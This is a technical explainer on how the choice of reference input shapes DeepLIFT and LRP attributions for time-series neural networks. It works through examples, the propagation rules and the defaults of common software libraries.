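# Choosing the reference for DeepLIFT and LRP in time-series models, and how much explanations depend on it

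## Why an attribution needs something to compare with

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explain a neural network's output by dividing a number the network has computed among the input values, so that each value gets a positive or negative share. DeepLIFT divides it relative to a second input, the reference (also called a baseline or background), which the user picks. LRP doesn't ask the user for a reference, though its formulas imply one. A plain black image is a possible reference for a photograph, but there is no such obvious candidate for a day of body temperatures or a month of electricity prices. A different reference can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

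A time series is a list of steps in order of time, each holding one or more measured values (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020, *Sequential Interpretability*). A time-series model works on a window of T consecutive steps, and each of the d variables measured at every step is called a channel. Hourly readings from ten sensors over one day make a window with T = 24 and d = 10, or 240 numbers. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys the networks used on such data: convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the series; recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next; and transformers, which relate every step to every other. Two common tasks are classification, where the model assigns the window to a class (such as normal heartbeat or arrhythmia), and forecasting, where it predicts values after the window. Each explanation concerns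 one output number, such as the score of one class or the forecast for one future hour.

An attribution gives each input value a signed score for its contribution to the chosen output. For the sensor window above, that makes 240 scores, one per step and channel. Software usually draws them as a heatmap on top of the series. Someone who sees a dark red patch over the vibration channel at 14:00 will want to say that the model predicted a failure because of the vibration at that time.

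Saying that a model produced an output "because" of an input implies a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. For a vibration sensor, "without it" could mean a reading of zero, the usual reading, or the reading an hour earlier.

### A linear model with two sensors

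The problem arises even in a linear model, so it doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. A linear model, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, multiplies each input xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results. The natural explanation is that input i contributed wᵢxᵢ. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug a model. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, also starts from this explanation when it introduces the method.

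Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that this rule is correct only if the comparison is with an input of all zeros. Let r be any other input one might compare with. Then

f(x) − f(r) = Σ wᵢxᵢ − Σ wᵢrᵢ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

Each term on the right involves a single input, so the difference splits exactly into one share per input, and the share of input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). When r is zero, this share is wᵢxᵢ again. If the model also has a constant term, it appears in both outputs and cancels.

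Now some invented numbers. A model computes a wear index for a machine from one time step with two channels, bearing temperature in °C and vibration in mm/s:

wear = 0.5 × temperature + 4 × vibration.

The current reading is 60 °C and 5 mm/s, so the index is 30 + 20 = 50. Here is the attribution of that 50 against three references.

| Reference | Index at the reference | Temperature | Vibration | Sum |
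|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0 °C, 0 mm/s) | 0 | +30 | +20 | +50 |
| Usual running (58 °C, 2 mm/s) | 37 | +1 | +12 | +13 |
| Hottest shift on record (70 °C, 4 mm/s) | 51 | −5 | +4 | −1 |

Temperature is the larger contributor when the reference is zero. It hardly contributes when the reference is usual running, and an engineer would check the vibration instead. Its contribution is negative when the reference is the hottest shift, because 60 °C is cool compared with that shift. The model and input are the same in all three rows and the arithmetic is correct, so the differences come from the reference.

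The contribution in the zero row also depends on the unit of temperature, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Rewriting the model to take Fahrenheit and return the same index for the same machine raises the temperature's contribution from 30 to about 38.9 if the reference stays at zero. If the reference is instead a physical state, such as 58 °C converted to 136.4 °F, the contribution stays at 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists affine scale invariance as a formal property of attribution methods, meaning that attributions should not change when the input, reference and model are all converted to the new scale. An all-zeros reference that stays at the number zero when the units change does not meet this condition.

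### Summation-to-delta

The last column of the table illustrates a property that the rest of the discussion relies on. Write φᵢ for the attribution of input i. Then

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(r).

The attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the reference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this property summation-to-delta. Other authors call it completeness or local accuracy. It gives the scores a unit. In the second row, +12 means 12 of the 13 points by which the index exceeds its usual level. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. When a method averages over many references, the attributions add up to f(x) minus the mean output for those references,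 as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out.

This property also explains why people often say that a heatmap shows how the prediction divides among the inputs, without mentioning a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this reading is fine if the output for the reference is close to zero, since the difference between the two outputs is then almost equal to the prediction. One can often choose such a reference for a class score, but in a forecast of temperature or demand, zero is just another value, and usually an odd one to predict.

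Summation-to-delta fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. In the linear model, the division follows from the algebra. In a model that multiplies two inputs together, it does not, so a rule is needed to divide the total. The methods below differ in that rule.

### DeepLIFT, LRP and two relatives

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) appeared as a preprint in 2016 and more fully in a 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who tested it on handwritten digits and simulated DNA sequences. The method runs the network on both the reference and the actual input, compares every neuron's activation in the two runs, and passes the differences back from the output to the inputs in one sweep. One reason for using differences is saturation. Suppose an output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. If both inputs equal 1, neither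 changing one slightly nor setting it to zero affects the output, so a method that looks only at such changes gives both inputs a score of zero. Comparing them with a reference of (0, 0) captures the difference they make together. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, which slightly predates DeepLIFT, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They designed it to break an image classifier's decision down into contributions of single pixels. LRP redistributes the score of one class backward through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Each input ends up with one relevance value, which counts for or against the class (*What is relevant in a text document?*). These values sum to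 the output f(x) rather than to a difference between outputs, so LRP satisfies summation-to-delta only where the output for the implied reference is zero. Mamalakis and colleagues state that unmodified LRP amounts to a comparison with zero.

Many experiments on references instead use Integrated Gradients or Deep SHAP, because both let the user set the reference freely.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works with the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope at the actual input suffers from the saturation problem, so the method moves in a straight line from the reference to the input, measures the slope along the way, and multiplies the average slope by the distance covered:

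IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

If a function of one variable rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its slope at x = 2 is zero. Between a reference of 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives ½ × 2 = 1, which is exactly the difference in output. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output.

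The reference enters this formula twice. It sets the distance (xᵢ − rᵢ), so an input value equal to its reference value gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. It also sets where the line starts, and so which intermediate inputs the method feeds to the network.

Deep SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over all possible orders. For a model, the players are the input values, and an input that has not yet joined is set to its reference value. Computing this exactly takes far too many runs of the network, since the number of subsets doubles with every input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Deep SHAP as a fast approximation. It computes Shapley values for small parts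 of the network and passes them backwards in the same way as DeepLIFT. Their version used a single reference, the average input.

Two years later Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, corrected this. For a set D of references, they proved, one should compute the Shapley values against each reference separately and average the results:

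φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φᵢ(x, r), summed over all r in D.

For a linear model the correction changes nothing, because the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) over the references is wᵢ times the distance from the average reference. For a nonlinear model it can change the attribution. Suppose f(x) = x², the input is 1, and the references are −1 and +1. The average reference is 0, which gives an attribution of f(1) − f(0) = 1. But the output at both references is the same as at the input, so the attributions computed separately are both 0, and so is their average. A signal that swings around its mean is in a similar position, so "Deep SHAP with the mean" and "Deep SHAP with a background set" are best treated as two different settings.

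We can learn a good deal about DeepLIFT from results for Deep SHAP. For neural networks, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) uses a form of Deep SHAP that applies DeepLIFT with one of its standard rules and averages the scores over references. This only approximates Shapley values, since *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's scores as biased estimates of the Shapley values for one reference. Results for Integrated Gradients are less informative about DeepLIFT and LRP, because its attributions depend only on the function that the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different attributions from DeepLIFT and LRP. The same change of reference could therefore change DeepLIFT's scores by a different amount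 than those of Integrated Gradients.

### A change of explanation is not always an error

Reference sensitivity is how much an attribution changes when the reference changes but the model and input stay the same. In a linear model, changing the reference from r to s shifts the attribution of input i by wᵢ(rᵢ − sᵢ). This shift is the same for every window, so we can calculate it in advance. In a neural network, the shift generally depends on the window too, so we have to measure it by experiment.

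The size of the change does not show whether it is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which the model multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁x₂, and the actual input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each input. With (1, 0) as the reference, it attributes 0 to the first input, which does not differ from its reference, and 1 to the second. Both attributions satisfy summation-to-delta, and both are right. The attribution against (0, 0) explains why the output is 1 instead of the 0 it would be with both inputs off, while the one against (1, 0) explains what switching on the second input did when the first was already on.

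Chen and colleagues (2021) give a medical example with the same structure. They trained a small network on tabular data from a US health survey to predict death within fifteen years, and used Deep SHAP to explain its output for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex contributed most when they compared him with the general population. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age contributed less, and his physical activity contributed much more. A doctor would probably want the second comparison, while an actuary pricing a policy for the whole population might well want the first.

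Chen and colleagues treat another change as a fault. With a convolutional network for small photographs, a single all-black reference left the dark pixels with almost no attribution, even where they were plainly part of the object. Averaging over 1,000 random training images restored attribution to those pixels. Chen and colleagues call the all-black result biased, but it correctly shows how the image differs from a black one, since black pixels don't differ. It misleads only readers who take the heatmap to show which pixels the network relies on. Similarly, in a time series, a sensor that has dropped to zero gets no attribution under a zero reference, even if the network raised the alarm because of it.

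Other changes should count as errors. If the two inputs in the earlier example, f = x₁x₂, are always equal in the training data, as with two thermometers in one room, then the reference (1, 0) is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in that data. This is harmless when f is computed from the formula, but a trained network's output at (1, 0) may be arbitrary because no training example constrained it. The attributions would still sum exactly to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the reference, but that difference would be measured from an arbitrary number.

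So for any reference, we need to know whether anyone wants to make that comparison and whether the model's output at the reference is meaningful. Mamalakis and colleagues, who work on climate prediction, add that the task matters. In regression, which includes forecasting, they see using several references as an opportunity, since each provides a different comparison. In classification, the classes already provide the contrast, and they think a single reference without any signal should be enough. This is easier to accept for photographs than for heartbeat recordings, where a flat line is itself a signal that corresponds to a diagnosis.

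## How DeepLIFT uses its reference

The user gives DeepLIFT the trained network, the input window, a reference window of the same shape and the output to explain. The reference affected only the distance xᵢ − rᵢ in the linear wear index, but in a neural network it also affects the slopes that replace the weights.

### From the reference window to an attribution

A typical neuron computes z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of its inputs xᵢ plus a constant b called the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to get its activation, h = σ(z). A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

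DeepLIFT first feeds the reference through the network and stores the values z⁰ and h⁰ for every neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues call h⁰ the neuron's reference activation. The user picks only the reference input, and all the reference activations follow from it. DeepLIFT then feeds in the actual input and subtracts the stored values to get Δz = z − z⁰ and Δh = h − h⁰ for each neuron.

The backward pass divides these differences among the inputs, using multipliers. If input i differs from its reference by Δxᵢ and contributes Cᵢ to the change in a later neuron, its multiplier is

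mᵢ = Cᵢ / Δxᵢ.

A DeepLIFT multiplier resembles a gradient, but it is calculated over the whole distance from the reference to the input instead of an infinitely small step. One rule is used to calculate the multipliers for a neuron's weighted sum, and another for its activation function.

The Linear rule applies to the weighted sum. As in the linear model, the constant cancels, so Δz = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. Input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is wᵢ for any reference.

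The Rescale rule handles the nonlinear function. Since h depends on z alone, all of Δh comes from Δz, and the multiplier is

m = Δh / Δz.

On a graph of σ, this is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the input point. Changing the reference moves one end of the line, which usually changes the slope. If z is almost equal to z⁰, the formula divides one tiny number by another. The ratio approaches the ordinary gradient as the difference between z and z⁰ shrinks, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient there instead. Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch networks, switches to the gradient when the difference falls below 10⁻¹⁰.

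The chain rule for multipliers joins the layers together. To get from input i to the output, multiply along each path and add up the paths:

m(xᵢ → output) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → hⱼ) × m(hⱼ → output).

Finally, the attribution is the input's multiplier times its distance from the reference:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × m(xᵢ → output).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with the gradient of each nonlinear function replaced by the average slope Δh/Δz. The reference therefore affects both the slope at every nonlinearity and the input's distance from it. They also found that DeepLIFT's results were usually close to those of Integrated Gradients on image and text tasks, especially for simple models. DeepLIFT uses a separate average slope at each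 neuron, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the network as a whole.

The Rescale slope prevents contributions from jumping at a threshold, such as one that triggers an alarm. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives x a contribution of 10.1 and the bias −10, although both contributions are zero just below the threshold. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero has Δh = 0.1 and Δz = 10.1, so x gets 10.1 × (0.1/10.1) = 0.1. Its contribution grows smoothly as x passes the threshold, and the bias gets none.

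### One pulse against four references

Here is a small detector for a pulse, meaning a middle value that stands above its two neighbors:

h = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 1).

The window is (1, 3, 2), so z = −1 + 6 − 2 − 1 = 2 and h = 2. Take all zeros as the reference. Then z⁰ = −1, because only the bias remains, and h⁰ = 0. The differences are Δz = 3 and Δh = 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/3. Multiplying it by each weight and each distance gives

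- φ₁ = −1 × (1 − 0) × 2/3 = −0.67
- φ₂ = 2 × (3 − 0) × 2/3 = 4
- φ₃ = −1 × (2 − 0) × 2/3 = −1.33

and these add up to 2. The table repeats the calculation for three more references: the window's own mean, a window with a dip in the middle, and another window that contains a pulse.

| Reference | z⁰ | h⁰ | Slope | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 2/3 | −0.67 | +4 | −1.33 | 2 |
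| Mean (2, 2, 2) | −1 | 0 | 2/3 | +0.67 | +1.33 | 0 | 2 |
| Dip (3, 1, 2) | −4 | 0 | 1/3 | +0.67 | +1.33 | 0 | 2 |
| Another pulse (2, 3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The zero and mean references produce the same output and the same slope, but the score for x₁ changes sign. The weight on x₁ is −1, so the detector responds more strongly when x₁ is low. The actual value of 1 is above the zero reference, which makes the score negative, but below the mean of 2, which makes it positive. The sign of a DeepLIFT score thus depends on both the weight and whether the value is above or below the reference.

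Every flat reference gives z⁰ = −1, and so the same output and slope, because the detector's weights add up to zero. But the reference's height still changes how DeepLIFT divides the 2 points among the inputs. With a flat reference of (3, 3, 3), the middle value gets nothing and its neighbors get +1.33 and +0.67. This reference stays at the height of the peak, so the window differs from it only in the lower values on either side. Checking that two references give the same output therefore doesn't show that they give the same explanation.

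The mean and the dip give the same explanation, although they are different windows. For a single neuron, the Rescale rule divides Δh in proportion to the terms wᵢΔxᵢ. These terms are 1, 2 and 0 for the mean and 2, 4 and 0 for the dip, so the proportions are equal. The dip is twice as far from the input as the mean, but has half the slope. In a network with many neurons, the slopes need not all change by the same factor, so two references like these may give different explanations.

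With the other pulse as the reference, the peak scores zero because both windows have a 3 in the middle. The detector still responds to the peak, since the multiplier for x₂ is 2 × 1 = 2, larger than in any other row. (The slope of 1 is the ordinary gradient, since Δz = 0.) The remaining scores reflect differences between the two pulses. The left neighbor is lower than in the reference, which adds 1 point, and the right neighbor is higher, which subtracts 1. These scores correctly explain why both pulses get the same output, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know why the detector responded at all.

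To illustrate the chain rule, suppose the network also has a second neuron, a level detector v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3), and the network's final score is h + v. For the window (1, 3, 2), v = 3 and the score is 5. With zeros as the reference, the level detector's slope is 3/6 = ½. The multiplier for x₂ is 2 × 2/3 through h plus 1 × ½ through v, or 1.83, so its attribution is 5.5. The attributions of x₁ and x₃ are −0.17 and −0.33, so the three sum to 5. With the mean as the reference, the level detector outputs 3 for both the window and the reference, so it contributes nothing to the total, which falls to 2. The reference therefore determines which detectors the explanation reflects, as well as which time steps.

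### When contributions cancel inside a neuron

The Rescale rule applies one slope to everything that enters a neuron, and this can hide an input that matters. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two sensor readings as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), with a = 5, b = 3 and a reference of (0, 0). Rescale gives the whole output of 3 to b and none to a, even though the output would be 0 if a were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients has the same problem, and they propose a second rule for nonlinear functions, RevealCancel.

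RevealCancel first sorts the terms wᵢΔxᵢ by sign. Call the sum of the positive terms Δz⁺ and the sum of the negative terms Δz⁻. The rule then measures what each group does to the neuron when it arrives first and when it arrives after the other, and takes the average:

Δh⁺ = ½[σ(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − σ(z⁰)] + ½[σ(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − σ(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δh⁻ = ½[σ(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − σ(z⁰)] + ½[σ(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − σ(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

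The positive terms get the multiplier Δh⁺/Δz⁺ and the negative terms get Δh⁻/Δz⁻, where Δh⁺ and Δh⁻ are the Shapley values of the two groups of terms, treated as two players. In the example with two sensors, each reading gets 1.5 of the 3 points.

The reference has more influence here than under Rescale. It determines each input's group, since the sign of wᵢΔxᵢ depends on rᵢ, and it sets the starting point z⁰ for every evaluation of σ. For the pulse detector with zeros as the reference, x₂ is in the positive group (Δz⁺ = 6) and its two neighbors are in the negative group (Δz⁻ = −3). This gives Δh⁺ = 3.5 and Δh⁻ = −1.5, so the attributions are (−0.5, 3.5, −1) instead of Rescale's (−0.67, 4, −1.33). With the mean or the dip as the reference, no term is negative, so nothing cancels and the two rules agree. They also agree with the other pulse as the reference, because the ReLU stays above zero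 throughout. Changing the reference may therefore also change whether the choice of rule matters.

RevealCancel can also pick up noise. Suppose a neuron has z⁰ = −2 and receives +3 from some inputs and −3 from others, so it is off in both runs. Rescale gives both groups a score of zero. RevealCancel gives the positive group +0.5 and the negative group −0.5, because the positive inputs alone would have switched the neuron on. In tests on DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers and using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer after them. But on handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

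### What the 2017 paper chose as references

Shrikumar and colleagues say that choosing a good reference requires knowledge of the field, and that it is sometimes best to compute scores against several references. They used three kinds of reference in their experiments.

In the DeepLIFT experiments on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the reference was all zeros because the background of the images is zero. A zero pixel means "no ink", so the reference is easy to imagine as a blank image.

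The DeepLIFT paper used two kinds of reference for simulated DNA sequences. Each sequence was 200 letters long and contained random background letters and short inserted patterns, or motifs, that the network had to detect. The network received each position as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. The first reference had the background frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) at every position. This represents an average background, although a real sequence has only one letter at each position. The second method shuffled each sequence several times and averaged the scores over the shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the same letters but breaks up the motifs, so the scores depend on the order of the letters rather than how often each occurs.

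Users of DNA models have since refined the shuffling. Tangermeme, a library for such models, uses a dinucleotide shuffle by default, according to its DeepLIFT guide, *Tutorial A3*. This shuffle preserves how often each pair of neighboring letters occurs. The guide says a reference should ideally be biologically plausible and not predicted to have the activity under study. It also shows the peak problem from the pulse detector in a realistic model. With a single shuffled reference, several letters inside an inserted motif scored zero because the shuffle happened to leave the same letters in those places. Averaging over more shuffles removed these zeros, and the scores changed less and less as the number of shuffles rose to 50.

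Exact matches like these are common when each input is one of four letters and rare when it is a temperature measured to two decimals. But a value close to its reference still gets a small score unless its multiplier is large, and a channel that records only on or off will often match its reference exactly.

One can also use the zeros deliberately, to study one part of an input. tangermeme shows how to make a reference by shuffling only one stretch of a sequence. Everything outside that stretch then scores zero by definition, and the remaining scores measure what the stretch adds to the prediction, given its surroundings. A time-series user could do the same by replacing only the last six hours of a window.

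### Does each class need its own reference?

Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2020) write in *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* that DeepLIFT's reference sample "has to be specified for each class individually". If so, a classifier with ten classes would need ten references.

DeepLIFT does not require a separate reference for each class. The class only determines which output neuron the backward pass starts from, and the reference activations come from a forward run that is the same for all classes. In Captum, the reference and the class are separate arguments, and one reference can serve every class. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zeros reference for all ten digits. Their DNA network had three outputs, one for each of two motifs and one for both together, and they used the same background frequencies as the reference for all three.

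Separate references would even spoil one of their tests. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8 and erased the pixels with the largest difference. If the attributions for classes A and B share a reference, summation-to-delta gives

Σ (φᵢᴬ − φᵢᴮ) = [f_A(x) − f_B(x)] − [f_A(r) − f_B(r)].

The differences between the scores then explain how far the input shifts the balance between the two classes. If the scores used different references, part of the difference would come from the references. tangermeme's instructions for comparing outputs are therefore to use exactly the same reference sequences for each.

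Someone might still have a practical reason to choose different references for different classes. A typical normal heartbeat is a natural reference for explaining why a network reported an arrhythmia. It is a poor one for explaining why the network called another heartbeat normal, because the two outputs will be nearly equal, leaving little difference to divide among the inputs. The user may then prefer an abnormal heartbeat as the reference. The choice depends on the question, and DeepLIFT works with either reference. Šimić and colleagues are more convincing when they say that choosing a good reference sample can be difficult.

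Shrikumar and colleagues handle the contrast between classes through the output instead. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities, or a sigmoid, which maps a single score to the range from 0 to 1. They explain the score before this step because the probability levels off as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), where the sigmoid gives 0.5. The input (50, 0) takes the probability almost to 1, so x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. The input (100, 100) is much stronger evidence, but the probability can't rise further, so x₁ and x₂ get only 0.25 each. With several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each input's average contribution over all classes, since adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

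### Gates in recurrent networks

The 2017 paper left some questions open, including how to compute a good reference from data and how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks. The paper predicted that DeepLIFT would be especially useful for recurrent networks because they often use functions that saturate. But many recurrent networks also multiply signals together, which neither the Linear rule nor the Rescale rule covers.

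The best-known example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and so controls how much of it enters or stays in the network's memory. The network computes the gate from the data too, so both factors can differ from their reference values. Let g be the gate and s the signal. Their product changes by

Δ(gs) = g⁰Δs + s⁰Δg + ΔgΔs.

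The first term belongs to the signal and the second to the gate. The third arises only because both changed, and the original rules don't specify how to divide it between them. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by each input's change counts this third term twice. Suppose the gate opens from 0.2 in the reference run to 0.8 while the signal rises from 1 to 3. The product goes from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. The gradient at the actual values assigns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the signal and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the gate, a total of 3.4. The excess of 1.2 equals the third term, ΔgΔs.

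Ancona and colleagues reported in 2017 that DeepLIFT diverged from Integrated Gradients on recurrent networks with such products and failed to produce meaningful results. They gave ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) as an example of a function where summation-to-delta fails. At (3, 2) the function equals 4, but with a reference of zeros the modified gradient attributes 4 to each input, for a total of 8.

Captum's 2026 code has a rule for products, taken from the SHAP software. It divides the joint term equally, so that each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's actual and reference values:

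signal: Δs × (g + g⁰)/2  gate: Δg × (s + s⁰)/2

In the example, the signal gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the gate gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which add up to 2.2. Captum applies the same idea to the matrix products that transformers use.

This corrects the sum, but dividing the joint term equally is a convention. The contributions would still add up to 2.2 if the whole term went to the signal or to the gate, so the gate's share could be anything from 0.6 to 1.8. The correct sum is therefore not evidence that DeepLIFT's explanations of an LSTM are now meaningful in the way that Ancona and colleagues found they were not.

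Captum can't apply DeepLIFT's rules to the sigmoid and tanh functions inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, including the LSTM, so Captum's documentation advises users to build their own version of the layer. Otherwise the backward pass uses ordinary gradients through the layer, and the attributions may not sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference.

In a recurrent network, the reference value at the first step can affect the reference activations at every later step through the network's memory. A reference that is constant over time doesn't generally keep the memory constant, since the memory may take many steps to settle. The same recorded value can therefore get different multipliers early and late in the window.

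### Peaks in different places

Convolutional networks for time series often contain max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in a stretch of steps. Shrikumar and colleagues called max pooling another open problem, because the input and the reference may have their highest values at different steps.

Captum handles the mismatch by assigning the whole difference to the step where the higher of the two peaks occurs. When the reference has the higher peak, the heatmap can mark a step at which the input shows nothing unusual. This is a reason to be careful with recorded series as references, because events in them can show up in the explanation. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) presents an R package that offers an alternative. Users can have the backward pass treat max pooling as average pooling, which spreads the score over the stretch.

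### What the software uses if the user chooses nothing

Koenen and Wright call the reference DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear functions, but most software lets users leave it out. The table also includes PyHealth, a library for models of health records.

| Software | Reference when the user gives none | Rule for nonlinear functions |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, DeepLIFT | Zero for every value | Rescale only |
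| Captum, averaged version | None; requires at least two references | Rescale only |
| innsight | Zero for every value | Rescale by default, RevealCancel on request |
| PyHealth | 0.01 for measurements, an "unknown" code for diagnoses and other codes | Rescale |
| tangermeme | Dinucleotide shuffles of the input | Rescale |

Only the DNA library builds its default reference from the input. The general-purpose libraries use zero, whose meaning depends on how the user prepared the data. Zero is an average reading if the user subtracted each channel's training mean, but in a channel of raw blood pressure it would mean the patient has no pulse. PyHealth's documentation recommends using a neutral clinical state as the reference when zeros aren't meaningful, but its code can't detect when they aren't.

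Defaults also differ in how they treat a gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output, which affects how far users can trust the sum. Captum can report the gap, and tangermeme warns when it gets too large. PyHealth removes it by multiplying all the scores by whatever factor makes them add up. PyHealth also falls back on ordinary gradients for operations it doesn't support. If a model consisted only of the gate and signal above, rescaling would shrink the gradient's scores of 1.6 and 1.8 to about 1.04 and 1.16. These would add up to 2.2 as required, but they would still differ from the equal split of 1 and 1.2, and users could not tell from the sum that PyHealth had used gradients for the product instead of DeepLIFT's rules.

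## The reference hidden in LRP

The reference in LRP is implicit in the method, and nobody picks it. It depends on the formula that passes scores backward and on how the user scaled the data.

### Conservation and the main rules

LRP first sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its output, f(x). Each neuron k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the total stays the same from layer to layer:

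Σ Rᵢ = … = Σ Rⱼ = Σ Rₖ = f(x).

The conservation principle fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that spreading f(x) evenly over all the inputs conserves relevance, and so does giving all of it to the first input. The division therefore depends on the propagation rule, the formula for dividing one neuron's relevance.

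Let aⱼ be the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ the weight from j to k, and zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ the contribution of j to k. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ, where zₖ is the sum of all contributions to k.

LRP usually includes the bias in the sum of contributions, treating it as one more neuron with a constant activation of 1. For the pulse detector h = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 1) and the window (1, 3, 2), the inputs contribute −1, 6 and −2, and the bias contributes −1. These add up to 2, which is also the output, so each LRP-0 score equals the corresponding contribution. The three input scores add up to 3, one more than the output.

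Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) that conservation holds among the inputs only if the network has no biases or the rule leaves them out. Leaving the bias out means dividing by 3 instead of 2, which gives (−0.67, 4, −1.33). DeepLIFT gave the same scores with a reference of zeros, because the detector is off at zero and both methods therefore split the same 2 points in proportion to wᵢxᵢ. Anyone comparing two LRP programs should therefore check how each handles biases.

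Three other rules modify LRP-0.

- **LRP-ε** adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator: Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ. This keeps the scores from exploding when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, but some relevance disappears. With ε = 0.5, the detector's inputs get (−0.8, 4.8, −1.6) and the bias −0.8, so 0.4 of the 2 points is lost.
- **LRP-γ** strengthens positive weights by using zⱼₖ = aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γ·max(wⱼₖ, 0)). With γ = 1, the inputs get (−0.25, 3, −0.5) and the bias −0.25. Letzgus and colleagues report that γ = 0 typically gives noisy explanations, and that larger values bring the scores closer to Shapley values in practice.
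- **LRP-αβ** divides positive contributions z⁺ and negative contributions z⁻ separately: Rⱼ = Σₖ (α·zⱼₖ⁺/Σz⁺ − β·zⱼₖ⁻/Σz⁻) Rₖ, with α − β = 1. The common setting α = 1, β = 0, or α1β0, ignores negative contributions and gives (0, 2, 0). With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs get (−0.5, 4, −1) and the bias −0.5.

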